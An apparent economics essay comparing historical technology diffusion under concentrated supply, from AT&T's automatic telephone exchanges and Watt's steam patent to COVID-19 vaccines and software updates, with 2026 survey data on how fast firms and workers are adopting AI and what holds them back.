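Many companies sold electric motors and tractors, so those cases tell us little about concentrated supply. The American telephone network is a better test. For most of the 20th century one company, AT&T, ran most of the network through regional subsidiaries, made its own equipment and decided when to replace it. Even so, AT&T only began replacing human operators with automatic exchanges 30 years after someone else had invented them, and it then took almost 60 years to move all its customers over.

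### AT&T's automatic exchanges

In early telephone systems, callers told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and she plugged in a wire to connect the two lines. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because his local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In later versions, callers turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved a series of switches until the lines connected.

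*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no better than operators and not much cheaper. By 1917 the machines could match operators on speed and accuracy, and AT&T's engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in June 1978.

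AT&T had good reason to automate quickly. A network of Q telephones has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As cities grew, operators had to learn more exchanges and pass more calls to one another, so AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its customer base. By 1930, American telephone companies employed nearly 190,000 operators, most of them young women. One writer warned that year that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

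Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to the many other tasks that depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. Each exchange needed new wiring and sometimes a new building. Customers needed new telephones, directories and lessons in dialling, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

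A simple model shows why AT&T couldn't easily automate one piece at a time. Each activity, such as billing, involves its own task and also call switching. The cost of the activity is

g = 1 − (α/2)(s + t) − βm

where s is 1 if the company automates switching and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the same for the activity's own task. The saving from automation is α. The company also saves β if the two tasks use matching methods, so m is 1 when both are manual or both are automated, and 0 otherwise.

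Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The activity costs 0.80 when people do both tasks, 0.85 if the company automates only switching, and 0.50 if it automates both. When β is more than half of α, automating only switching makes the company worse off. To benefit, it has to automate both tasks together, which it will do only if the savings cover the cost of all the new equipment.

To see how much else changed, Feigenbaum and Gross searched newspapers and company records and found 688 American cities that had switched at least one exchange by April 1940. They compared census records of telephone workers in smaller cities before and after the switch. The number of operators fell by more than a third relative to cities that hadn't switched, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose. These figures support the idea that automation involved a wider reorganisation, but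 they can't show that the reorganisation caused the delay.

Small towns were the main reason for the later delay. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, a network with ten times as many telephones saves about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had automated at least partly, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. AT&T had to install equipment at every exchange, even those with few customers. An AI developer can sell accountants in a small town the same service it sells in New York, so this part of the delay is a poor guide to AI.

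Some smaller telephone companies installed Strowger's machines in rural exchanges before AT&T used them, because they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T's managers may also have been reluctant to change. Gabel recounts in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, objected in 1913 that dial service wasn't automatic, since the subscriber did all the work.

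Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's monopoly explains its delay in automating telephone exchanges. Regulators let the company raise its prices to cover new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991. But state post offices ran the telephones in both countries, so all three cases involve a dominant supplier, and we can't tell from them whether competing companies would have moved faster.

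### Why a monopolist might wait

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a general reason to expect less innovation from a monopolist. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year from an old product and could earn $12 million from a better one. The new product would add only $2 million a year because its sales would replace sales of the old one, which economists call the replacement effect. A newcomer that captured the whole market would gain all $12 million. If the new product cost $5 million a year to launch, the newcomer would launch it but the monopolist wouldn't.

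The monopolist has a much stronger reason to act if it expects a newcomer to launch the product anyway, because waiting could cost it the $10 million it already earns. A frontier developer with close rivals is in this position.

Size, however, encourages adoption, because a large company can spread the cost of new equipment over more sales. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. They think competition would probably have discouraged automatic switching too, because each telephone company would have had fewer customers. A company that controls its whole distribution channel can also change its product, prices and customer service together, without persuading independent distributors.

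AT&T doesn't fit the simple version of Arrow's argument. As Galambos (1992) pointed out, economists don't expect much innovation from monopolies, but under Vail AT&T became one of the most technically advanced companies in the United States. Even with inventive laboratories, it could be slow to change its exchanges.

### The telephone after Bell's patents

The telephone's early history is closer to an experiment, because the number of suppliers rose suddenly. Alexander Graham Bell's company, which became part of AT&T, controlled the American industry through two patents. The first expired on March 7, 1893, and the second on January 30, 1894, according to Scientific American. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market.

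The number of telephones grew by an average of 6.3 percent a year between 1885 and 1894. Gabel shows that it then grew by 19 percent in 1895, nearly 48 percent in 1899, and still 23 percent in 1905. According to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*, there were 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894 and 6.1 million at the start of 1908, a 23-fold increase. Bell's yearly revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907.

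While its patents were in force, Bell mostly served the business districts of large cities, at high prices. The independents went to small towns, suburbs and farms that Bell had neglected, and Bell then began to expand faster too. By 1902, nearly half of the American cities with telephone service and more than 4,000 people had two or more telephone companies. But rival networks often refused to connect with each other, so some businesses had to pay for two telephones.

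AT&T argued in its 1909 annual report that competition had made no difference to its prices. Its price for business customers had fallen since 1894 by about 48 percent in cities with a rival company and by 47 percent in cities without one. Purple Motes objects that AT&T could have compared only cities that already had telephones in 1894, which leaves out the places that got their first service because of competition. Bell may also have cut prices in cities without a rival to keep one from arriving. Gabel adds that there was no sign of comparable price cuts while the patents were in force.

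Better equipment and rising incomes would have increased telephone use anyway, so competition can't account for the whole 23-fold rise. But evidence from other countries also suggests that competition increased telephone use. Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, found more telephones per person and lower prices in European countries where telephone companies competed, as long as the government didn't threaten to seize the companies' assets. Wallsten also found, after adjusting for differences such as income, that state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones per person than private ones.

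### Watt's steam engine and AT&T's transistor

James Watt's 1769 patent lasted until 1800, and historians still dispute whether it slowed the spread of steam power. Boldrin and Levine argue in *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly* that Watt used the courts to block competitors and delayed the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. They say rivals kept their improvements to themselves until the patent expired. *James Watt* (2009), a Cambridge University Press summary of their argument, reports that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and 4,000 a year over the next 30 years.

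The contrast is smaller in percentage terms. If Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, as Nicholas Crafts estimated, these figures imply that steam power grew by roughly 3.6 percent a year under the patent and 5 percent a year afterwards. Steam power for a Lancashire textile mill also cost about the same in 1830 as in 1800. If Watt's monopoly had kept the cost high, we would expect the cost to have fallen once anyone could build his engine.

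Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure engines came only after 1800, but think this was partly because many people considered them too dangerous. They suggest that Watt's patent may even have helped, by prompting the engineer Richard Trevithick to revive high-pressure steam as a way around it. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses new archival material to show that Watt and his business partner were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license the engine. The case that the patent caused a long delay now looks weak.

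Better evidence comes from the transistor, the small electronic switch that AT&T's laboratories invented in 1947. In 1952, while facing an antitrust lawsuit, AT&T began to license its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms. A licence cost $25,000 in advance and came with training. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compared how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's transistor patents and similar patents from other owners. Licensing raised citations to AT&T's patents by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. Citations did not rise further after 1956, when a legal settlement ended the royalties, so access seems to have mattered more than price.

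Nagler and colleagues measured inventions that built on the transistor, not the transistor's use across the economy. They also couldn't fully separate the effects of the licences and the training, or tell whether the same inventions would have come later anyway. Still, a sole owner helped its technology develop by letting outsiders work with it. Frontier developers do something similar when they sell access through an API, but not when they keep their best model for their own researchers.

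### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of a technology from a few suppliers spreading fast. Vaccination campaigns began in December 2020, and health workers had given a billion doses by late April 2021, according to Fortune's *More than 1 billion COVID vaccine doses have been administered* (2021). By about mid-2022, the total had passed 12 billion and 61 percent of the world's population was fully vaccinated, according to BBC's *Covid vaccines*.

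COVID-19 vaccines had fewer suppliers than telephone service did in 1900, but more than there are leading AI developers today. Countries used more than two dozen vaccines, according to *Tracking Coronavirus Vaccinations Around the World*. Vaccines Today reported that the European Union had approved only five when the world total reached 10 billion doses. Their makers had built on technologies that were established or that researchers had created before the pandemic, so the vaccines would look much slower if we counted from that earlier work.

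Several things made the campaigns fast. Governments ordered doses before they knew which vaccines would work, and usually gave them out free. Many people badly wanted protection, and some employers and governments required it. Recipients only had to turn up for one or two injections. Feigenbaum and Gross similarly note that the vaccines and antibiotics of the mid-20th century spread quickly without significant changes in how doctors worked.

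Delivery still caused delays. The US government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but fell far short, BuzzFeed News reported, because vaccinating people was harder than shipping doses to the states. Wealthy countries had bought much of the early supply. They began sharing doses with poorer countries in earnest only in August 2021, after vaccinating much of their own population, according to ONE, an anti-poverty organisation. A year later they had delivered 1.6 billion of the 2.7 billion doses they had promised, but demand had dried up. At one point 82 percent of people in Latin America had received at least one dose, compared with 37 percent in Africa.

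With so few suppliers, governments could sign large contracts quickly, but the richest buyers could take most of the early output. If AI developers lack the computers to serve everyone, they might likewise sell their capacity to the customers who pay most.

### Software updates

Software companies can reach existing devices faster than any vaccine maker can reach patients. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 as a free upgrade for most people with recent versions of Windows. It counted 14 million devices running Windows 10 after one day and 75 million after four weeks. Microsoft hoped to reach a billion within two or three years but took until March 2020. Phones that ran Windows sold badly. Many businesses also had to check that their other programs would still work, so they kept Windows 7 until Microsoft was about to end support for it.

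Google put its social network, Google+, in front of many people who barely used it. It promoted the network through Gmail, YouTube and its other services, and for a time gave a profile to everyone who opened a Google account. In 2018 the company admitted that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the next year. OpenAI had more success when it moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, but those users already came to ChatGPT for help.

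A supplier's update can affect the economy within hours if the software already does important work. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1 percent of the total, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Customers didn't have to approve the update because they had already given CrowdStrike permission to change the software. Repairs took days because staff often had to restart machines one by one.

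The failure shows how quickly a change can spread, but a useful improvement might not have as large an effect. A fault can stop an airline's check-in desks at once, whereas a better program may save time only after staff have learned to use it. A better AI model could also have sudden effects, but mainly at firms that had already handed work to AI and let the developer replace the model automatically.

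### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Suppliers | Speed | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exchanges | One dominant company | Almost 60 years from first to last | Rebuild exchanges, retrain staff, teach callers to dial |
| Telephones after 1894 | Thousands of companies | 23 times as many in 14 years | Pay for a line |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Makers of about two dozen vaccines | 61 percent of the world in about 18 months | Turn up for injections |
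| Windows 10 | One company | A billion devices in under five years | Accept an upgrade or buy a new device, and check other programs |
| CrowdStrike's update | One company | 78 minutes | Nothing |

The number of suppliers doesn't predict speed in these cases. The slowest and fastest technologies were each controlled by one company, and telephones spread faster after thousands of companies entered the market. How much users had to change is a better guide. People who received the vaccines or the security update had to reorganise almost nothing, while AT&T had to rebuild its operations around automatic switching. Recipients also didn't have to pay for the vaccines, and the danger of the disease gave them a reason not to wait.

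When users have to change little, a single supplier can still make entry much more sudden. One security company can send a faulty update to all its customers on the same morning, which a hundred separate companies probably wouldn't do. But having a central supplier doesn't make a product worth using, as Google+ showed.

These cases are a very weak sample. They are famous partly because they were unusually fast, slow or disastrous, and there are far too few of them to separate the effect of concentrated supply from the effects of price, urgency and government support. Their speeds are also measured to different endpoints. The figure for exchanges runs until the last small island changed over, while the figure for vaccines stops when 60 percent of the world was fully vaccinated. AT&T's switch to automatic exchanges took about 20 years to reach 60 percent.

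## How fast AI is being adopted now

In spring 2026, 45 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs, but it helped with only about 6 percent of working hours. That autumn, about a quarter of American firms used it. Adoption has grown quickly and fairly steadily, but most firms that use AI say it has not yet affected employment or productivity.

### Firms that report using AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot only to write emails could truthfully answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025.

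The Bureau then changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and more than 17 percent said yes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes both versions and warns that the answers are not comparable. A chart that joined them would show adoption rising by about 70 percent within weeks, but only because the question had changed.

The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of survey results from the consultancy Kent Applied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8 percent for answers collected up to May 3. Firms answer about the previous two weeks, so this matches the table's figure for the period ending April 19.

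In October, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence", the Bureau reworded the question again. The share was 24.2 percent in the next survey and 25.0 percent in the one after, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

We can compare this pace with that of hybrid corn by fitting Griliches' logistic curve. If every firm eventually uses AI, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under eleven months implies a slope of about 0.5. The answers to the old question, which rose from 3.7 to 10 percent in about two years, give almost the same slope. At that rate, adoption would take about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent. This is within the range for hybrid corn and much faster than most of the innovations in Manuelli and Seshadri's comparison, which took 15 to 30 years. But it is a guess that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60 percent ever do, the curve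 fitted to the same figures would flatten out around 2030.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30 percent in February. The share was 23.8 percent among firms with 20 to 49 employees, the group that includes our forty-person accounting firm, and 23.3 percent among firms with one to four. Adoption also varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, about 40 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14 percent in retail.

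Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it. Suppose a town has a hospital with 900 staff that uses AI and nine shops with ten staff each that don't. Only 10 percent of the employers use AI, but 91 percent of the workers work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

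Surveys of executives give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 said their firms used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares several such sources. TechInformed's account of the note lists possible reasons why the figures differ, including how surveyors phrase the question, how much use a respondent thinks is worth mentioning, and a wish to look modern. At our accounting firm, the partner who pays for a chatbot might say yes while the office manager who fills in government forms says no.

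The executive survey suggests that the number of firms using AI may not rise much further. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that in a newer round of the survey, covering seven countries from May to July 2026, only 4 percent of firms on balance expected to start using AI within three years. If that is right, most of AI's future effect will have to come from firms that already use it.

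### Firms that pay for AI

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay an AI company. More than half did in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That share is about twice the Census figure, even though it leaves out firms whose staff use only free tools or AI built into other software. Ramp's customers are probably not typical, since a company that manages its expenses with new software may also be quicker to buy AI.

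The Ramp figures also show which developers firms pay. OpenAI's share of businesses rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's share began growing much faster in early 2026 and had overtaken OpenAI's by October. Total adoption rose steadily over the same period. Firms can evidently change or add a supplier much faster than new firms start paying for AI, probably because a firm that already uses one model needs little preparation to use another. A good release can therefore move a lot of revenue among a handful of developers without changing the wider economy much.

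### Workers and households

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since 2024. The share of employed adults who use it for their jobs rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Adoption for any purpose, at work or at home, rose from 44.6 to 61.8 percent over the same period (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*).

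Other surveys mostly show similar results. Gallup asked 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work at least occasionally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists a survey in which use at work fell.

Reported AI use is higher among workers than among firms, partly because employees can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and the person who answers a survey for the firm may not know. At home, people mainly use AI to look things up. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a Census survey from June 2025 in which 35 percent of adults said someone in their household had used AI to search for information in the past two months, while 4.5 percent said they had used AI instead of hiring a person.

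Adoption is much less even across the world than access might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in release dates probably explain little of this gap.

### Compared with the computer and the internet

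*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick et al., 2024) found that generative AI had spread among workers about as fast as the computer had, and that total use, including at home, had grown faster than use of either the computer or the internet. To compare the technologies, Bick and his co-authors copied the wording of questions that the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in 1981 for the computer and ChatGPT in late 2022 for generative AI.

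In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) start counting earlier, from what they call the first usable product. They count computers from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale, and generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Both columns of this table use 1995 as the starting year for the internet.

| Use at work | Share of workers | Years since mass-market product | Years since first usable product |
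|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 25 percent | 3 | 7 |
| Computer, 1993 | 46 percent | 12 | 16 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42 percent | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, August 2024 | 33 percent | Under 2 | 5.5 |
| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45 percent | 3.5 | 7 |

Measured from the later start date, AI reached 45 percent adoption in less than a third of the time the computer took, and much faster than the internet. Measured from the earlier date, AI took a little under half as long as the computer but about as long as the internet, so its lead over the internet depends on which start date is used.

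ChatGPT is a better starting point than GPT-2 for measuring how long AI takes to spread once people can use it. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, but few people could do useful work with it, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model. The Apple II, by contrast, was sold in shops. But by 2022 most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection, which early users of those technologies had to buy. This is part of the reason AI has spread faster than those technologies in the table.

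The comparison also doesn't account for how much each person uses the technology. A secretary who typed on a computer all day in 1984 and a manager who asks a chatbot two questions a week in 2026 each count as one user.

Esposito and Zhang compare AI, which 24 percent of firms used in October 2026, with electric motors, which supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after long-distance transmission from Niagara Falls began. AI looks faster by this comparison, but a share of firms is easier to raise than a share of power. A factory that bought one small motor in 1904 would have counted as an adopter in a survey like the Census Bureau's, even if steam still supplied most of its power.

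### How much of the work AI does

The share of employed Americans who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in spring 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If the weekly users worked average hours, they used AI for about 14.5 percent of their working time at the start and 16 percent at the end. So most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from an increase in the number of users. The typical user relied on AI only slightly more, although the models improved a great deal in between.

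New users may have held down the average, because people tend to begin with a few simple tasks. Assisted hours are also a poor measure of delegation. An accountant who spends ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then lets it work all afternoon may report ten minutes of assistance. If firms began to use AI as a drop-in worker, assisted hours could stay flat or fall.

The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* tracks how much longer workers say their work would have taken without AI. The estimated savings rose from 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in spring 2026, though growth almost stopped in the latest quarter. At a forty-person accounting firm with average use, AI would help with about 100 of the 1,600 hours that staff work each week and save about 35, a little less than one full-time job. These figures rely on workers' estimates, and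 people may find it hard to say how long a report would have taken without help.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it was above half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and above 70 percent for none. The most common uses were reading documents for technical information, preparing research reports and looking for trends in data.

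AI's capabilities explain only part of this pattern. Medical secretaries used AI at a rate of 16.8 percent, compared with the 61 percent predicted by a common measure of what AI could help with. The researchers point to privacy and the consequences of mistakes. Among people who do similar work, some use AI for many more tasks than others, and those with at least six months' experience with it use it for more. This fits Dario Amodei's view that use would keep growing for a while even if developers stopped releasing models. It doesn't prove that view, because the keenest people may have started first.

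In the Census Bureau's longer questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26, which Tabarrok summarises, 64 percent of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Fifteen percent had trained staff, another 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. Among firms using generative AI, 85 percent used it to write or edit documents and emails, and 13 percent used it for programming. If Bresnahan is right that most of the gain from a technology comes after firms reorganise, roughly two-thirds of the firms using AI had not yet begun the changes that bring most of the gain.

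### Effects on jobs and productivity

In the same questionnaire, the Bureau asked how AI had affected a firm's total employment over the previous six months. Of the firms using AI, 2.3 percent said it had raised employment, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, when about 5 percent of firms used AI, 94.6 percent of those firms had reported no change. Tabarrok found essentially the same result after giving large firms more weight.

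Executives gave similar answers. More than 90 percent of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment at their firms over three years, and 89 percent saw none on productivity. On average, they used AI for just 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Neither group seems to expect a sudden transformation. But executives who hardly use AI may not be good judges of what future models will do, and most answered before the main model releases of 2026.

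A firm that hires fewer beginners than it otherwise would have can also truthfully report no change. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs used a similar method and put the gap at 20 percent by August 2026. In Denmark, however, researchers using detailed government records ruled out effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI. Young people's employment in exposed occupations may also have fallen for other reasons, such as cuts at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

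No effect on jobs is visible across whole industries. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Existing workplaces in industries more exposed to language models lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the margin of error. New workplaces in these industries didn't create more jobs. Other studies they cite found that 10 to 20 percent more new firms formed where AI is most useful to founders, but many of those firms may not employ anyone yet.

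Esposito and Zhang use a model to argue that these figures rule out a sudden arrival. In it, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient at using computing power, so firms hand over more tasks to it. If this happens overnight, existing firms immediately need fewer workers but take years to find customers for extra output, so paid hours fall by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, growing sales and new products offset most of the lost work as it happens, and hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. American payrolls show no fall of 4.6 percent.

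This test is useful but narrow. It rules out only a sudden improvement of roughly the size Esposito and Zhang assumed, and only if firms adopted it immediately. A model that arrived suddenly but that firms adopted slowly would not show up in the payroll figures. They acknowledge that the figures would also look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

The time that workers say they save gives a rough upper estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In 2024, Bick and his co-authors calculated that saving 1.4 percent of working hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, the latest saving of 2.2 percent would raise it by about 1.7 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is also Tyler Cowen's guess for AI's effect on growth. It would already be more than steam added to British productivity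 growth in its best decades, by Crafts' estimate, though less than computers added to American growth between 1974 and 1990.

For this to happen, firms would have to turn all the saved hours into extra output. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may start another one, check the report more carefully or go home. Eighty-nine percent of executives saw no change in sales per employee, which suggests that much of the saved time has not yet become output, but a gain of one or two percent over three years would also be hard to notice.

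Investors have moved faster than users. US private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to figures Esposito and Zhang cite from Stanford's AI Index. The 2025 total was a little under 1 percent of annual US output of roughly $30 trillion. The productivity J-curve predicts this heavy spending before any measured gain, but overly optimistic investors would also spend this way.

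### Whether any release caused a jump

ChatGPT is the clearest candidate for a sudden entry into the economy. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI jumped in the months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. OpenAI had already sold programmers access to related models, so the jump probably owed as much to a free chat page that anyone could use as to a better model. The measure also counts every firm that paid for AI, however little it spent. By September 2023, fewer than 4 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

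OpenAI's switch of ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025 is a better test of how much a single release can affect adoption. Between the August and November surveys, the share of employed Americans using AI for work rose by 3.4 percentage points, the largest quarterly rise in Bick and colleagues' series. But it had already risen by 2.3 points in each of the previous two quarters, and total use, including at home, rose by only 1.4 points over the same period, its smallest quarterly rise. These figures show little evidence that GPT-5 brought in many new users.

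Adoption by firms shows no obvious break either. Under the broader Census question, the share of firms using AI never rose by more than 1.1 percentage points between one survey and the next. It grew nearly twice as fast from late April to early October 2026 as over the previous five months, so adoption was gradually speeding up. In the six weeks from late July, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the share rose by 2 points, about twice the average pace. The price cut may have helped, but the share had also risen by more than 2 points in May and June, before the cut, and it fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in February, so part of any short-run change is noise.

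Firms have also become good at predicting their own use of AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025, when about 9 percent had planned to use it. In 2023, firms expected their use of AI to grow much faster than it did.

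Adoption has been fast by historical standards, and smooth since the initial jump. But almost four years after ChatGPT's release, AI's effect on output and employment is still too small for most firms to notice, so its entry into the economy has been neither fast nor sudden.

These figures don't rule out the later jump that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, when firms would hand whole jobs over to AI. The Census Bureau's longer questionnaire has an early sign of this. Among firms where AI had taken over some of employees' tasks, the share that said it had taken over "a large number" of them rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. But only a tenth of firms using AI said it had taken over any tasks, so those reporting "a large number" were still about one in 800 American firms.

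## Whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own adoption

The argument that capable AI would deploy itself assumes that AI can remove the obstacles that now keep firms from using it. The obstacles British firms cite most often are a lack of skills and having no use for AI. A better model could help with both, but it could do much less about liability, regulation or employees who fear for their jobs.

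### What British firms say holds them back

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 UK businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32 percent of businesses used AI, twice the share a year earlier. The largest obstacle was limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for the business, cited by 67 percent of firms using AI and 78 percent of those planning to use it. Among firms that didn't use AI, 65 percent cited the lack of a clear business case or proof that it would pay.

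The first round of the survey, published as *AI Adoption Research* by DSIT (then the UK's science and technology department), gives a more detailed list of obstacles. In spring 2025, interviewers asked 3,500 firms what had ever kept them from adopting AI and how significant each obstacle was. Multiplying the share of firms that named an obstacle by the share of those that called it significant gives roughly the share of all firms that found it significant. The last column of this table is a judgement about what a much better model could do, not a survey result.

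| Obstacle | Firms that named it | Firms that found it significant | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71 percent | 44 percent | Partly |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60 percent | 36 percent | Largely |
| No tools for developing models | 48 percent | 31 percent | Largely |
| Too complex to integrate or scale | 29 percent | 20 percent | Largely |
| Unclear regulation | 28 percent | 20 percent | Mostly not |
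| High cost | 23 percent | 17 percent | Partly |
| Ethical concerns | 22 percent | 18 percent | Mostly not |
| Missing or messy data | 21 percent | 15 percent | Largely |

Few firms had ethical concerns, but those that did were the most likely to call their obstacle significant. A lack of skills mattered to twice as many firms. On these figures, better AI could ease most of the common obstacles, which supports the idea that AI can remove obstacles to its own adoption.

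However, the firms were mostly thinking about simple tools. Of those using AI in 2025, 85 percent used it to process or write text and only 7 percent used agents. Large firms, which have more systems to change, were more likely than others to say that unclear regulation or cost had kept them from using AI more widely. DSIT also left out most of health care, education and public administration, where rules tend to be strict.

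In the 2025 survey, 71 percent of firms that had adopted AI tools had considered them for about a year first. Firms answered to the nearest year, so some may have decided within weeks. Among firms planning to add text tools, 48 percent expected to do so within a year. Among those planning to use agents, only 24 percent expected to start within a year and another 24 percent expected to wait more than two years, though just 50 firms answered this question.

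The share of firms citing the most common obstacle, that AI is irrelevant to them, fell from 51 to 38 percent between the two surveys. Some may have changed their minds because models improved, but firms also copy one another, and many told DSIT's interviewers that they had adopted AI to avoid falling behind. One transport company was waiting for driverless lorries, which fits Dwarkesh Patel's view that slow adoption reflects what AI can't yet do.

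### Skills and integration

Some firms told DSIT that their staff were too busy to look into AI. A construction company knew what it wanted, but its records sat in "too many various systems that don't all link together". An agent that writes software could connect those systems. For the busy firms, it could study the business and suggest where to start.

Many companies now use AI agents to write software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organisations were extending their use of coding agents across the organisation. Nearly a third had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools. This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce the cost of fitting AI into a business, because programming is a large part of that work.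 But deciding not to buy a program doesn't show that the homemade one works, or that anyone will maintain it.

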